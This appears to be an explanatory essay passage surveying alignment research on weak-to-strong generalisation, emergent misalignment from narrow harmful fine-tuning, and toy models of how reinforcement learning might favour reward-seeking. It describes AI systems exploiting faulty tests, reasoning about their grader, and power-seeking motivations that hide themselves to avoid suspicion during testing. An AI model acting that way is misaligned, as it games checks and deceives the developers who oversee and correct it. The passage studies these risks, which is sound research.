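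The experiment also reverses the pessimistic version of the comparison with parity. If a student already represents the correct answer, the supervisor's mistakes are the hard part to learn. Burns and colleagues tested a very simple pattern of mistakes, in which the labels of the longest prompts were all wrong, and the students learned it much faster than a small model's natural mistakes. They didn't test mistakes that depend on a parity.

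The correct answers could still be read from the student's activations, as they could in the models that Mallen and colleagues trained. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original model's final activations. After the model was fine-tuned on the weak labels, a new probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier for a probe to recover, even though the model's own answers were less accurate than the probe's.

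The language models may have had an advantage because their pretraining text contained many similar questions with answers. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem in a test with images. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label pictures for a model pretrained on images without labels. The student reached 64.2%, recovering 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet and the 74.9% ceiling. A strong representation of the task can therefore help even if the model saw no explicit answers in pretraining.

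### Training only on easy questions

Developers might avoid wrong labels by training only on questions that people can answer reliably, as in Christiano's original proposal. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as before, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well across the full range of difficulty.

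The labels were correct, so the poor results on hard puzzles didn't come from rewarding mistakes. The models may have learned an easy policy in place of a better one they could have used, or they may have been unable to find the winning move under any policy. These experiments don't show which. A test of honesty on hard questions would have the same ambiguity unless researchers could establish separately what the model knows.

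### How far bad behaviour spreads

Another way to separate policies is to train a model to behave badly on one narrow topic. If every training example contains harmful medical advice, at least two policies fit the data: giving harmful answers only to medical questions, and giving them to all questions. The labels reward bad behaviour in this case, but they don't determine how widely it should spread. Researchers call the spread of misbehaviour beyond the training topic emergent misalignment.

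According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task. Both policies give the harmful answers that training rewards, so this would be a difference in learnability. The narrower policy may be harder to learn because "be harmful on medical questions" includes a condition that "be harmful" doesn't.

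Li and colleagues found that how far harmful behaviour spreads depends heavily on the training data. They fine-tuned models on harmful datasets, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 ordinary prompts that leave room for a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the average training prompt in the model's activations. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be more harmful on prompts closer to that average. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

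The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 neighbouring prompts before calculating the correlation, and they reported the layer where it was strongest. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts also left more freedom in how to answer, which may have made harmful answers more likely. The insecure code dataset didn't have this problem.

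Format had a large effect too. Li and colleagues rewrote some datasets without changing their content, for example by turning bad medical advice into programming exercises. The same material produced more misalignment as advice than as code, and changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also compared the directions in the activations that separate misaligned answers from ordinary ones. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). For medical advice and insecure code, it was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model's behaviour worse.

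These results fit neither a purely narrow policy nor a single general tendency to do harm that every harmful dataset activates. By analogy, training on honest answers might have more effect on questions the model represents as similar to the training questions than on distant ones. But Li and colleagues didn't compare honesty with imitation, and we can't tell from distance alone which of the two policies would spread.

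Such experiments are also sensitive to accidental patterns in the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. After the researchers equalised the lengths and kept the content, they could make the same models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. An experiment on honesty would also need to equalise lengths, because a model might learn to give longer answers if the honest answers in its training data happened to be longer.

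### Motivations that earn the same reward

The behavioral selection model describes what reinforcement learning does when several motivations lead to the same score. It treats an AI's behaviour as the result of many internal patterns, each making certain actions more likely in certain contexts. When an action earns a high reward, training strengthens the patterns that led to it. To predict which patterns will remain, researchers work out which actions each would lead to during training and how much reward those actions would earn.

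Suppose a coding assistant earns reward for each test its program passes, and one test is faulty, so only an incorrect program can pass them all. The table compares four motivations. Its last column describes an experiment in which developers credibly offer the AI a high reward for something harmful.

| Motivation | With the faulty test | After developers fix the test | Offered reward for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
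| Do what the user wants | loses some reward | full reward | declines |
| Earn as much reward as possible | full reward | full reward | accepts |
| Gain power after training | full reward | full reward | may decline to avoid suspicion |
| A set of habits, such as "pass every test" | full reward | full reward | depends on the habits |

While the test is faulty, training works against the intended motivation because it rewards the wrong behaviour, and it would do so whichever motivation was easier to learn. After the repair, all four motivations earn the same reward.

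Suppose, as a simplification, that each round of training multiplies the odds of one motivation against another by a factor that depends only on the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the factor is 1, so a motivation that was 99 times as likely as the other before training is still 99 times as likely afterwards. If the less likely motivation receives slightly more reward, so that each round multiplies its odds by 1.05, the two become equally likely after about 94 rounds.

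The starting odds therefore matter, and so does anything else that makes one motivation easier for training to reach, such as familiarity from pretraining. Exploration matters too, because training can't strengthen an exploit that the system never tries. Many current models probably finish training without finding some exploits that would have earned more reward.

The behavioral selection model leaves out several important factors. Developers test systems and discard those that behave badly, which can remove an obvious reward-seeker but leave one that hides its motives. An AI that reflects on its own aims might change them in ways that training didn't select for. The basic model also doesn't describe how quickly a system gets better at acting on each motivation, which matters when comparing honesty with reward-following.

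### A toy model with two skills

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, adds this missing element. It defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about how to achieve reward and acts accordingly. On any attempt at a task, the system either reasons this way, with probability p, or doesn't. Let r be its average reward when it does, called its reward-seeking skill, and s its average reward when it doesn't, called its local skill. Then

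expected reward = p × r + (1 − p) × s.

Training changes p, r and s together. Reasoning about reward becomes more common when r is larger than s, and rarer when s is larger. Each skill also improves with practice, at a speed that depends on how learnable it is and how often the system uses it. Both skills can eventually reach the same maximum, so neither has a permanent advantage.

Suppose the system reasons about reward in only 1% of attempts, and that r is 0.6 and s is 0.5. The essay describes all three quantities by their log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. With these starting values, the slopes of the expected reward are

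- for p: p(1 − p)(r − s), or about 0.001;
- for r: p × r(1 − r), or 0.0024;
- for s: (1 − p) × s(1 − s), or about 0.25.

If training moves each log-odds at a rate equal to its slope, the local skill improves about 100 times as fast as the reward-seeking skill, mostly because it gets 99% of the practice. The local skill catches up in less than two units of time. Even if the gap never closed, p would need about 1,100 units to rise from 1% to 50%. So reward-seeking does not take over, even though it worked better at the start.

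The outcome changes if the skills differ enough in learnability. With the same starting values, reward-seeking could win if the local skill were on the order of 1,000 times slower to learn. If the two skills started out equal, the reward-seeking skill would have to be more than 99 times as learnable just to pull ahead, because it gets one ninety-ninth as much practice. This is a difference in learnability in the strict sense, because both policies can earn the maximum reward. But it has nothing to do with Fourier degree, and the essay doesn't derive either skill's learnability from the structure of a task.

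### What happens with many environments

Developers train current systems on many different tasks, or environments. In *Physics of RL*, learning in one environment can transfer to others. A habit of asking what the grader wants might help in all of them, while a trick for one kind of programming problem might help only with that kind. The essay therefore predicts that, under suitable assumptions about transfer, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

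In the example, suppose that reasoning about reward transfers completely between environments and local skills don't transfer at all. Training on N environments then pushes up p, the probability of reasoning about reward, N times as strongly, while each local skill improves no faster. On the order of 1,000 environments would be enough for reward-seeking to become dominant before the local skills caught up. If the system initially reasoned about reward in only 0.1% of attempts, it would take on the order of 10,000 environments.

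So the required number of environments grows about tenfold when the starting probability falls tenfold. The essay's simulations show a similar pattern, with a nearly straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. The pattern persists when the environments differ and transfer depends on their similarity, provided that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

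The essay assumes that both conditions hold in real training but doesn't test them. It also assumes that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, that effects from different environments simply add up, and that practising one skill never improves another. If practice did improve other skills, reward-seeking could become more likely, because a system that reasons about its grader can still use what it has learned about the task. The calculation assumes training on all environments at once, although the author found similar results in some trials that introduced increasingly difficult environments in sequence.

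A commenter objected that the model doesn't penalise a system for each skill it has. Such a penalty should favour one general skill over hundreds of separate ones when both give the same performance. If reasoning about reward only adds an extra step to skills the system needs anyway, it shouldn't develop at all.

Another objection, more important for the comparison with the intended policy, is that a skill can transfer well between environments without being reward-seeking. Arithmetic does, and working out what a user wants and doing it could too. The toy model counts both this policy and narrow tricks as local skill, since neither involves reasoning about reward. If the intended policy transferred well and the graders were accurate, the same equations would predict that more environments strengthen it too. Diversity by itself therefore favours general strategies, and the model doesn't establish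 that the winning one would be reward-seeking.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* focuses instead on where training starts. In its model of reinforcement learning, the solution the system learns can depend on which strategies it explores first, because strategies that succeed early get more practice. Pretraining and early fine-tuning on honest behaviour might therefore have a lasting effect, even if another policy could earn as much reward. Like the prediction about diversity, this is a hypothesis from a toy model.

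### Signs of reward-seeking in trained models

*Physics of RL* reports that its author and colleagues had seen language models start to reason about reward in real training, without anyone deliberately training them to. This shows that a model can take its grader into account, which the theory requires. It doesn't show whether the grader rewarded this behaviour more or whether it was easier for the model to learn than an equally rewarded alternative.

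Exploiting a faulty test is even weaker evidence of reward-following. A system might do it because it wants reward, because it learned the habit of making tests pass, or because it misunderstood what its developers wanted. In each case the exploit earned reward, so finding it after training is not evidence that the intended behaviour was hard to learn.

The essay proposes experiments that could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about reward gives a language model a known advantage. They would first fine-tune the model so that it sometimes reasons this way, then run reinforcement learning on each environment separately, measuring how fast each skill improves and how much it transfers to the others. They would then train on several environments together and check whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting probability,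 as the theory predicts. The graders would have to give the intended behaviour and reward-seeking the same maximum score so that the experiments test only learnability.
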